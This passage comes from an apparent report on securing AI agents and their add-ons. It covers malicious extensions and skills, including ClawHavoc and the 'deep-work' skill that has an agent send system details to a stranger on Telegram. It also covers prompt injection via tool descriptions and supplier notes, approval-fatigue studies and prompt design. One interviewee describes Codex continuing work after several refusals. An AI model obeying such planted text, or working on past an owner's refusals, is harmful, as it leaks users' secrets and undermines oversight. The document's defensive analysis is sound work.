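3. On February 17, the new owner released an update. Image search still worked, so users had little reason to suspect anything.
4. The updated extension removed protections that websites use to control which scripts can run on their pages.
5. Every five minutes it asked an outside server for code, which it then ran on each page the user opened.

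John Tuckner of Annex Security, who analysed the update, explained that "the actual malicious code never appears in the extension's source files." A reviewer would have seen only a function that creates images. The extension used this function to trigger the downloaded code. The same developer had created ShotBird, a screenshot extension with 800 users, which also changed owners and became malicious. Google had given it a "Featured" badge a year earlier.

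Some attackers build up an extension's user base themselves before making it malicious. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* describes five extensions, with 300,000 users between them, that had behaved normally since 2018. In mid-2024, an update made them download new code every hour. The security company Koi reported this in late 2025. Years of normal behaviour are therefore weak evidence that an add-on's next version will be safe.

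Google has changed its rules for browser extensions several times since 2010. The changes mostly limit what an extension can reach, and they help less when someone misuses access the user has already granted.

| Rule | What it changed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Optional permissions | An extension can ask for access when the user first needs a feature | Developers can still ask for everything at installation |
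| Access by site | Users can restrict an extension to certain sites, or to pages where they click its icon | Users have to find the setting, and an ad blocker needs most sites anyway |
| Renewed consent | Chrome turns off an updated extension if its new permissions call for a new warning, until the user accepts | An extension that already reads every page can start copying them without a new permission |
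| Manifest V3, released in 2020 | Extensions must include all their code in the package, where reviewers can see it | QuickLens still found a way to run code from outside |

Users also see a new consent prompt only when an extension requests more permissions. A change of owner alone does not trigger one, although users based their original decision partly on trust in the old owner.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

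OpenClaw users share skills on a public registry called ClawHub. Koi began auditing it in late January 2026 and on February 1 disclosed a coordinated attack, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi first counted 341 malicious skills, a figure cited in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026). By February 5, the security company Antiy had raised the count to at least 1,184 skills from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

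*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains how the attack worked. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones, and inflated their download counts and ratings to move them up the listings. Once installed, the skills collected passwords saved in browsers, cryptocurrency wallets, and the keys that give access to AI services and other computers. Publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old, so the attackers could easily try again.

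ClawHub first responded by having VirusTotal, a service that combines many malware scanners, check the published skills. According to *SoK* (2026), the checks included comparing files with known malware, having a language model analyse what each skill does, and rescanning everything daily. OpenClaw warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet."

A later study supports the warning. For *After the Party* (2026), Xiong and Zhang copied the registry's listings several times between March and July 2026, as the registry grew from 33,399 skills to 68,096. By June, each listing showed results from three scanners: VirusTotal, a language model, and a program that looks for suspicious patterns in the files. The scanners gave conflicting results for 38% of the skills that all three had checked. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446.

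To find out which scanner was right, two people with experience in the field judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Of the skills they thought needed a closer look, the language model had flagged 61%, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern scanner 22%. They would also have flagged about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

The reviewers flagged anything that deserved human attention, including poor safeguards around payments or private data, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of apparently clean skills are malicious. The sample also came from 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an earlier copy, so the rates may not apply to the whole registry. But the figures are a good reason not to treat a clean scan as approval.

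Other users' opinions are not much help either, because 78% of skills had no stars or comments in June. Of the skills the researchers could read, 85% contained text suggesting a privileged action, most often running shell commands or using the network. Many skills need to do this for legitimate reasons. ClawHub has also made outside checks harder, since the public archive of skill files went offline and the registry stopped showing the text of comments.

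### How plain text can do harm

A skill can be dangerous without containing a program. Its main part is usually a file of ordinary-language instructions called SKILL.md. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent uses a skill. The agent first reads a short description to see whether the skill suits the request. If it does, the full instructions go into the agent's context, and the agent follows them with its own tools. It runs any scripts that come with the skill only when the instructions call for them.

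One example is "deep-work", a real skill whose stated purpose is to record periods of concentrated work and chart them. If the user asks for a chart of the last seven days, the agent only needs to read some local records. But the skill's instructions also include sending the report to a stranger on Telegram, along with details of the computer, its network settings and the history of typed commands.

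A scanner that looks for malicious code can miss this because the model writes the harmful command only when the skill is in use. A sentence such as "send the report to this address" is normal in a skill for sharing reports, so a scanner has to compare it with the skill's purpose and with what the user asked for. This may be why the language-model scanner caught more than the other two on ClawHub, though it still missed many.

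A skill can also tell the agent to read a web page and follow the instructions there. The skill's author can change that page after the skill has been scanned, much as QuickLens downloaded its code later. This is prompt injection, except that the owner installed the skill that points to the instructions, so the agent has more reason to trust them.

### Permissions for each add-on

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies Android-style permissions to tool servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Many tool servers run on the owner's computer with all of the agent's rights. Under AgentBound, each server has a manifest listing the files, network addresses and secrets it needs, and a separate program blocks access to anything else.

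The researchers describe an attack in which a server for Google Maps contains code that secretly replaces Google's address with the attacker's. The code stores the attacker's address only as a series of numbers, so a quick reading won't reveal it. If the manifest allows connections only to Google, the attack fails even if nobody has noticed the code.

The researchers used software to generate these manifests from the source code of the 296 most popular servers. They sent 96 to the developers for review. Those who replied accepted 80.9% without changes, and none needed a permission that the system lacked. The researchers also ran several malicious servers, and AgentBound blocked most of the attacks while adding an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

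The manifests limit only what the server does. Bühler and colleagues describe a weather tool that works normally at first, then changes its description to tell the agent to read a settings file and find access keys. AgentBound can stop the weather server from opening the file, but if the agent opens it with its ordinary file tool, only a limit on the agent can prevent that. Text-only skills have the same problem because they have no program of their own to restrict.

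SkillScope checks each action against the user's task, so it can assess text as well as code. It first maps the steps in a skill's instructions and scripts and picks out those that don't seem to fit the skill's stated purpose. It then generates plausible user requests and runs the skill with and without each suspicious step. It classes a step as excessive if the request didn't authorise it or the job succeeds without it. In the deep-work example, the chart still appears when the agent sends nothing to Telegram, so the Telegram step is excessive.

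In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope scored 94.5% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Wu and colleagues then applied it to 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 (almost 10%). Careless authors, rather than criminals, may have written many of these skills.

SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that a doubtful step runs only when the task calls for it. In tests, this cut excessive actions by 89%, and every legitimate task still succeeded. But if the step is a sentence in SKILL.md, the added condition is presumably also text, which the model could ignore. SkillScope also can't find behaviour that appears in neither the skill's files nor the test runs, such as instructions on a web page that change later.

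### What a skill system needs

Each skill should have its own list of permissions. In Chrome, declared permissions reduced the harm even from badly written extensions, but only because each extension had a separate list. A harness could similarly limit the agent's tools to those on the skill's list when it loads the skill's instructions. The limit would have to last for the rest of the session, because the instructions stay in the context and nobody can tell which later actions they influenced. If a job needs one skill that may only use the web and another that may only read mail, no tool is on both lists. Running each skill in a separate session, and passing only the results between them, avoids this conflict.

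Skills and plug-ins should stay at a fixed version until the owner chooses to update them. Automatic updates delivered the malicious code to QuickLens users. Fixing the version also delays security repairs, but add-on authors often don't make them. Hsu and colleagues found that 60% of Chrome extensions had never had an update, and that half of those with known flaws were still in the store and unrepaired two years later. For most skills, it is reasonable to wait a few weeks before updating unless the new version fixes a security problem. Waiting helps only if someone discovers the attack in that time, and nobody reported the ShadyPanda extensions for over a year. A skill with a fixed version can still fetch new instructions from the web, so skills that do this are best avoided.

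An update that requests more access should require new consent. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes a manifest, only as an illustration, with the information a harness would need for this: the version, the exact permissions, an expiry date, and a digital signature that identifies the publisher. With such a manifest, a harness could tell the owner that a calendar skill now also requests permission to send email, or that it has a new publisher. If a text-only skill has no manifest, the harness has nothing to compare, so it should treat any change to the skill's instructions as a request for more access. It should show the owner the changed sentences, which are usually easier to read than changed code.

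Removing a skill should also end its access to accounts. Taking a bad add-on out of a store often doesn't remove it from people's computers. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) reports that when Google and Microsoft withdrew ModHeader, an extension with 1.6 million downloads and hidden spyware code, existing users still had to delete it themselves. Deleting a skill also doesn't cancel a token it has copied. If every skill has its own token, the harness can cancel that token without disconnecting the other skills.

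Until harnesses do this, the owner has to do it by hand. After removing a suspicious skill, they should cancel its tokens on each service's website and check the agent's saved memories for instructions it may have left behind. They should also change every password and key the skill could have read. If the agent had full access to the computer, that includes all passwords saved in the browser.

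## Why people stop reading approval prompts

If the owner's limits allow an action and no rule settles it, the harness has to prompt the owner. In Yan's experiment, people left four out of five rules on "ask", so much of an agent's safety can depend on prompts. A prompt protects the owner only if they read it and can tell a bad request from a good one. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. This could be because nearly all the requests are fine, or because hardly anyone reads the prompts.

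People approve prompts carelessly for several reasons, which need different remedies. One is habituation, the decline in attention to something seen repeatedly, which happens even when a person is trying to pay attention. Because few prompts involve real danger, people also learn, correctly, that reading them rarely changes the answer. Some prompts contain text the user can't understand, so reading them doesn't help. Prompts also interrupt whatever the user would rather be doing. Approval fatigue is usually a mixture of these causes. Removing prompts for harmless actions helps with most of them, but not when the user doesn't understand a command.

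### When it is reasonable not to read

Reading a prompt is worth the effort if

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the request is harmful, q is the chance that the reader notices, L is the loss if a harmful request goes through, and c is the cost of reading. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one prompt in 5,000 is harmful, that a careful owner notices half of the harmful ones, and that reading takes 15 seconds. The owner then has to read 10,000 prompts, which takes about 42 hours, to prevent one accident. That is a bad bargain if the accident would be a scrambled folder that a backup restores in ten minutes, and a good one if it would destroy the only copy of the family photographs.

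People who approve hundreds of prompts without reading them aren't necessarily lazy. But the potential loss from a wrong approval varies enormously from one prompt to the next, and the owner can't tell how large it is without reading. A habit that forms on requests to list a folder carries over to a request to delete one. Owners also base their sense of how likely a request is to be harmful on ordinary days, so their estimate is far too low on the day the agent opens a malicious web page.

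Approval rates are hard to interpret. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, someone who judged every request correctly would approve 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people push back when they can see what they are agreeing to, but some of the gap exists because people also reject plans when they would prefer a different approach.

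Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts. Users may have become less careful since then, or the agent may be making fewer requests that deserve a refusal.

### Attention fades even when people try

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, tracked habituation in 15 people who spent half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five consecutive days. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Although the rating task gave them a reason to keep looking, activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings repeated. Eye tracking showed that the average number of fixations, the points where the gaze comes to rest, also fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth.

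Attention partly recovered overnight, but by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery. Half of the warnings changed appearance each time they were shown, with a red background, a symbol or an animation. Attention to these warnings fell more slowly, which is good evidence that repetition itself caused the decline.

People in a scanner aren't protecting their own computers, so the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment with people installing apps on their own mobile devices. By the end, participants heeded permission warnings substantially less, even though they saw fewer than five a day on average. An agent can easily produce five prompts in a few minutes. Warnings that changed their appearance lost less of their effect. BYU Marriott's *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from the researchers' university, says small changes in appearance led people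 to heed warnings 20% more of the time.

Habituation also makes people miss changes in what a prompt says. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier online experiment in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third.

Harmless notifications can also make people more likely to ignore approval prompts. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even when people can consciously tell the two apart. If an agent announces every finished job in the same kind of box it uses for permission requests, its owner may learn to ignore both.

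### What Windows learned from User Account Control

Microsoft ran into most of these problems with Windows Vista in 2007. Three quarters of Windows computers had a single account with full administrator rights, so any program could change the whole system. Vista's User Account Control (UAC) made programs run with ordinary rights. When a program needed more, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user to approve.

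In late 2008, Fathi reported for Microsoft in *User Account Control* that people using administrator accounts at home approved 89% of the prompts. After Microsoft and other developers cut the number of prompts, the share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%, but the approval rate rose slightly, to 91%. Fewer prompts evidently didn't make people more inclined to refuse, though most of the remaining requests may have been legitimate.

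The wording was a separate problem. In one of Microsoft's laboratory studies, only 13% of participants could say specifically why a UAC prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one. With new designs that showed, for example, where a file came from, 83% could. A difference that large suggests that the text many Vista users had been reading told them very little, although Microsoft was testing its own designs, and explaining a prompt is easier than refusing a bad one.

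Many prompts were also redundant. Someone who downloaded a program had to confirm it in Internet Explorer and again in UAC. One user complained of having to confirm things they had just told the computer to do. These prompts interrupted people without giving them any new information, so people probably learned only to click faster.

Windows itself caused about 40% of the prompts. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, a follow-up post from January 2009, announced four settings for Windows 7, from always asking to never asking. The default no longer asked when users changed Windows settings themselves. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* adds that users could install updates from Windows Update without a prompt. Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* reports the company's estimate that users would see 29% fewer prompts overall. These figures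 don't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

UAC's clearest success was getting developers to rewrite software that required administrator rights for no good reason, which didn't depend on users reading the prompts. By August 2008, the number of different programs and tasks that triggered prompts had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149. Prompts can't improve an agent's commands in this way, because the model writes new commands for each task.

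### Warnings that people heeded

By 2013 many security experts had concluded that users ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested this with records of more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown during normal browsing. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
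| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most of the warnings about malicious and fake sites. These warnings filled the whole page and were almost always right. Users have more reason to doubt warnings about a site's identity, which often appear because the site's owner has made a mistake in its settings. We would expect this difference if people read warnings when doing so is likely to be useful, and it means that careless approval isn't inevitable.

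The difference between the browsers in the last row suggests that presentation matters too. Firefox showed a picture of a policeman, used the word "untrusted" and required three clicks to continue, while Chrome required one. But Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, which could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

Firefox remembered exceptions and Chrome didn't, which affects their clickthrough rates. If someone turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning, their clickthrough rate is 50% in Firefox, which shows the second site's warning only once, and 90% in Chrome, which shows it every time. The extra clicks needed to bypass a warning in Firefox probably mattered less than one might expect, since 84% of people who made the first two also made the third.

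Defaults influenced how long an answer lasted. Firefox stored an exception permanently unless the user turned that option off, and about a fifth of those who continued past the warning turned it off. Akhawe and Felt reasonably see this as a sign that people were thinking. But around four fifths let one decision cover every later visit to the site, much as an agent's owner does by accepting "don't ask again".

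Technical skill didn't seem to help. Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's warnings about fake sites, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Using Linux gives no extra protection against a fake site, so Linux users may have been more confident.

### What agent users say they do

Programmers report similar habits in recent surveys. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use agents at work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

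Most people said they adjust to the risk, with about three quarters checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. This rations attention sensibly only if people can recognise a risky request at a glance. They can't do that with "python3 setup.py", one of the uninformative prompts in Zhong and colleagues' reports. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees had approved an action and then watched the agent do something they didn't expect.

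People who are careful in general don't necessarily review approval prompts carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands and reading sensitive files. Sixty-four per cent often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among everyone else, which was not a reliable difference.

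Hearing about the dangers evidently isn't enough to change people's habits either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but it doesn't mean that knowledge makes people careless.

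Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in each file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without reading the request. This may be because they are more careful people, or because diffs gave them something concrete to check.

Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people are often reluctant to admit that they approve prompts without reading them. Both also cover software workers. Home users may pay even less attention, since 30.8% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

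### One dangerous command in a long session

For direct evidence, someone has to show people a bad request and see what they do. Anthropic published such a test in August 2026. A research company it had hired recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study:

1. The testers worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts.
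2. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.
3. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran in either case.
4. Anthropic's automated reviewer judged the same commands.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that the reviewer would have allowed. Both would have let 110 commands through.

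Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The early figure is arguably more important. About five in six testers who saw the command early let it through, before the session could have tired them much, so they either already had a habit of approving prompts without reading them or had some other reason not to care.

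The participants had good reasons not to care, since the project wasn't theirs, no photographs or savings were at risk, and they were being paid to finish a job. Akhawe and Felt's review of laboratory research suggests that such conditions can affect how people respond to warnings. In one study of browser warnings, more than 40% of participants said the setting had made them more willing to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to complete the task. In another, 53% of all participants ignored a warning on a bank's site, compared with 36% of those using their own passwords.

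The study comes from the same announcement as Anthropic's figures on shell rules, so the company again had an interest in the result. The announcement doesn't list the commands or give the number of harmless requests the testers and the reviewer refused. The comparison is incomplete without that number, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier post, where it called automated review "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

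The study is strong evidence that people can approve a plainly dangerous command while doing other work. It is weaker evidence of how often they do so on their own computers, so its exact percentage shouldn't be applied there. But even an owner who caught such commands three times as often as the testers did would still miss about 59% of them.

Yan's participants did much better when they had to approve every action, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect:

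| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants |
|---|---|---|
| Who they were | 1,053 paid professional testers | 34 people outside the software industry |
| Main task | Coding | Supervising the agent |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A description in plain language |
| Bad requests | One per session | 7 out of 18 |
| What counted as bad | A clearly dangerous command | Anything the task didn't call for |
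| Share stopped | 13.6% | 59.6% |

More than a third of the requests in Yan's study overreached, so participants had a good reason to read each one, and they had no other work for a prompt to interrupt. The study's definition of a bad request was also much broader. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach but would bother few people, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the phone call raises the share of bad requests blocked to about 68%.

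The gap between 13.6% and 59.6% doesn't measure how much plain language helps, because so much else changed too. Yan's figure is better read as what people can manage in favourable conditions, with 18 short prompts and nothing else to do. Even then, 12 of the 34 participants let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch. An owner with only one copy of a file should keep it out of the agent's reach rather than rely on refusing the prompt.

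## Which actions to ask about and what to show

Each prompt that a harness drops leaves the owner more attention for the rest, provided it drops the right ones. The calculation for whether a prompt is worth reading can, with small changes, show whether it is worth displaying at all. The harness should ask when

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is unwanted, r is the chance that the owner catches it, L is the loss that no undo can recover, and c is the cost of the interruption.

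The inputs below are illustrative. If the owner's time is worth $20 an hour and an interruption takes 45 seconds, c is $0.25.

| Action | p | r | L | p × r × L | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft, with the old version saved | 5% | 50% | $0.30 | under $0.01 | No |
| Edit a draft, with no old version | 5% | 50% | $20 | $0.50 | Yes |
| Delete the only copy of a photo folder | 1% | 50% | $5,000 | $25 | Yes |
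| Delete a photo folder that has a safe backup | 1% | 50% | $3 | under $0.02 | No |
| Send a $400 payment | 2% | 50% | $400 | $4 | Yes |

Being able to undo an action changes whether the agent should ask about the draft and the photos, because L shrinks to the few minutes it takes to restore them. Most payments can't be undone, so a payment needs a prompt however good the owner's backups are.

More prompts lower r. In Anthropic's test, it fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If r is 5%, a prompt about the unsaved draft prevents only $0.05 of expected loss and is no longer worth showing. A prompt about the photo deletion is still worth showing because it prevents $2.50, but the owner would now approve 19 out of 20 mistaken deletions. An unnecessary prompt therefore takes up the owner's time and also makes later prompts less effective. If it lowers r by one percentage point for the next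 request to delete photos, the expected loss from that request rises by $0.50, twice the cost of the interruption.

The formula only compares asking with not asking, so an action that passes the test isn't necessarily safe. Even with r at 50%, the prompt about the photos leaves an expected loss of $25. When the remaining loss is that large, the owner needs a backup or a limit as well.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives the agent an interruption budget, which caps how many questions it may ask in a session. A cap makes sense for questions such as which folder name the owner prefers. It shouldn't cover payments, because an agent that had used up its questions would have to pay without asking or abandon the job.

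### Sorting actions by their consequences

Nobody can estimate p and L for every action, so a harness needs to sort actions into categories. The two most important questions are whether the owner can reverse the action and whether it affects other people, money or secrets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds the questions of how confident the agent is about what the user meant and whether it has done this kind of thing before.

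The guide lists reading files among the reversible actions that generally need no approval. That works for a recipe, but reading a bank statement should need approval because the owner can't take back what the agent has already sent to a model provider. Yan classifies what a tool does separately from how sensitive its data is. The table below makes the same distinction for a home computer.

| What the harness does | Which actions | Examples |
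|---|---|---|
| Runs the action | Easy to reverse, within the task, and no effect on other people, money or secrets | Reading files in the task's folder, editing a note whose old version the harness has saved |
| Holds the result for review | Reversible, but large or a matter of judgement | Renaming 800 photos, rewriting a letter, drafting an email |
| Asks for confirmation | Hard to reverse, or affects other people, money or private data | Sending the email, paying a bill, deleting an only copy, opening bank statements |
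| Never runs it | No foreseeable job needs it, or it would weaken other controls | Reading saved passwords, deleting backups, changing the agent's own permissions |

The same action can fall into different categories depending on the circumstances. Deleting the only copy of a photo needs confirmation, but if the harness first moves the photo to a separate folder, it can hold the deletion for review. Holding results also replaces many small prompts with one larger decision, which the owner can make when they have time.

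A file's location can be a rough guide to the consequences of changing it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientists in which agents edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking. Agents always need approval to write anywhere else in the home folder, because they could otherwise change their own permission settings. On a home computer, the harness could forbid agents outright from changing those settings.

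People say that some things should be off limits to agents. Of the 107 software workers who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights. Only 23.4% ruled out deleting files, although 69.2% said in answer to another question that they were less willing to allow deletion than other actions. These answers are hypothetical, and Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" when they had to set actual rules. A harness should therefore come with a short list of "never" rules already turned on.

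Some of the developers' choices don't suit home use. In the same survey, 58.9% of the developers would never let an agent access email or other personal information, but many people install OpenClaw to deal with their email. Their agent has to be able to read the inbox, but it can still be required to ask for confirmation before sending anything.

Some "never" rules should be harder to override than others. Anthropic designed the reviewer in Claude Code's automated review mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to do this has to leave that mode or run the command themselves. The extra step makes an accidental approval less likely, and it is a small burden because users rarely need to do this.

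### Describing the effect

Suppose the owner asks an agent to free up disk space, and the harness shows this command:

`find ~/Pictures -type f -iname "*.jpg" -mtime +730 -not -path "*/Favourites/*" -delete`

Someone who knows the program can work out that it deletes old photos. But even an expert can't tell from the command how many photos it will delete or whether other copies exist. A better prompt would be:

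> Permanently delete 4,312 photos (38 GB) from Pictures?
>
> These are JPEG photos last changed more than two years ago, except those in Favourites. They will not go to the bin. The backup drive has copies of 3,672. The other 640 exist only here.
>
> Your request: "free up some disk space"
>
> The agent's explanation: old photos take up the most room

The command doesn't show the most important fact, which is that 640 photos have no other copy. The owner could back those up before approving. For an email, the equivalent facts are the recipients and attachments. For a payment, they are the payee, the full amount and whether it will repeat.

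The harness can find most of these facts without relying on the model. It can run the same search without the deletion, count the results and compare them with the backup. It can't do this for every script, since a script may select the files to delete only while it runs. In that case the prompt should show that the effect is unknown, and the owner has good reason to refuse or to have the script run on copies of the files.

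Many people skim permission requests, so a request should state the action's effect first, with the full command available underneath for anyone who wants it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% said they check which file a request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. They also recommend showing whether the user can reverse an action and how.

At least in the past, OpenClaw's approval dialog showed the command, the folder it would run in, the program's location and which agent was asking, according to an older edition of its documentation, *Exec approvals*. These details identified the command precisely but didn't explain what it would do, so the owner had to work that out.

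The agent shouldn't write the main description of an action in the approval prompt, because a model that has misunderstood the task, or is following planted instructions, will probably describe the action wrongly too. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports tests with simulated approvers in which having trusted software write the prompt mattered more than showing it on a second device. The agent's explanation can still help the owner spot a misunderstanding, as long as the prompt labels it as the agent's.

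The action that runs also has to match what the prompt showed. Under European rules for online payments, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and a change to either one cancels the approval. A harness could similarly ask again if the number of photos to be deleted grows between the prompt and the deletion.

A refusal can be ambiguous as well. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex's new method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. In the photo example, "not this way" would let the agent look for other space to free, while "don't delete any photos" would become a rule for the rest of the task.

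### An experiment on showing consequences

An accurate description of one action can hide the effect of the whole task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A planted instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a prompt about the email alone gives the user no reason to refuse.

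In November 2026, the researchers published an experiment testing four ways of presenting such requests. Eighty volunteers each used one interface and made 12 decisions. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
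| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last interface showed the user's restriction word for word, the exact email and attachment, and a statement of the combined effect: the attachment came from raw invoice data, and sending it would give that data to the auditor. Reviewers could open the log entries behind this statement. They had to judge for themselves whether the email broke the restriction, because the interface didn't include a verdict.

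Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further. After statistical adjustment, the reduction was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the arrangement may have made no difference to safety. People did decide about five seconds faster with it than with the log.

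The consequence statement did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the statement or the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better. The study had only 20 people per interface. Half of all requests were unsafe, and owners who see a bad request once a month will probably read less carefully.

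The consequence view took 17 seconds longer to read than the short description, but raised the share of unsafe requests that people caught from 45% to about 76%. At $20 an hour, the extra time costs about nine cents, which is worth paying if p × L is more than about 30 cents. That justifies the consequence view for the illustrative payment, where p × L is $8, but not for the saved draft, where it is less than two cents. Detailed prompts make sense for the few actions that need confirmation, but would be a nuisance if every action had one.

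The harness has to know where each file came from to state an action's consequences correctly. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records every file the agent reads and links it to the files the agent writes afterwards. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. It caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 when part of the record was missing. Shell scripts on a home computer could easily leave such gaps, because one tool call can read and write many files. The permission prompt should show where the record is incomplete, since a confident but wrong summary could be worse than none.

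### Approving a plan and checking partway through

A plan lets the owner judge the whole job before the agent changes anything. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which shows that they are willing to say no when a proposal gives them something to discuss.

For an inbox, a useful plan might be: "Archive 1,940 newsletters older than a year, delete nothing, and leave messages from your contacts alone." The owner can immediately see whether the agent has mistaken archiving for deleting. But the plan can't show whether the agent will later depart from it or make a mistake in a command. The harness should therefore enforce the plan's limits where it can, for example by blocking deletion for the rest of the job, and ask the owner again if the agent needs to exceed them.

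On long jobs, the owner may also want to check partway through. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents. When the final result was wrong, people usually searched from the beginning for the first mistake, corrected it and waited for the agent to redo everything after it. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

The researchers then built a model that chooses when to ask. It extends work by Eric Horvitz, who weighed the expected benefits and drawbacks of software stepping in at a single moment. For each possible checkpoint, the model adds the time needed to check the work to the expected time to find a mistake and redo the steps after it. It works backwards from the last step to find the schedule of checks with the lowest total time. Mistakes add up quickly, since an agent that gets each step right 90% of the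 time completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and an 85% to 90% chance for each of the last three. Once the user has verified step 1, the model schedules checks after steps 2, 3 and 5. It skips the check after step 4 because the later steps are more reliable.

Forty-eight people tested these schedules with a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Checking partway through cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it to checking only at the end. The effect on the total time depended on where the mistake was:

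- Tasks with an early mistake took about 29% less time overall.
- Tasks with a mistake in the middle took about 2% less.
- Tasks with a late mistake took 4.5% more, because the earlier checks had found nothing.

Nearly every trial contained a mistake, and the simulated agents were less reliable than current ones, so the time savings today would probably be smaller. The model also counts only time, so sending a wrong email could count the same as moving a file to the wrong folder, although only the file move can be undone. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

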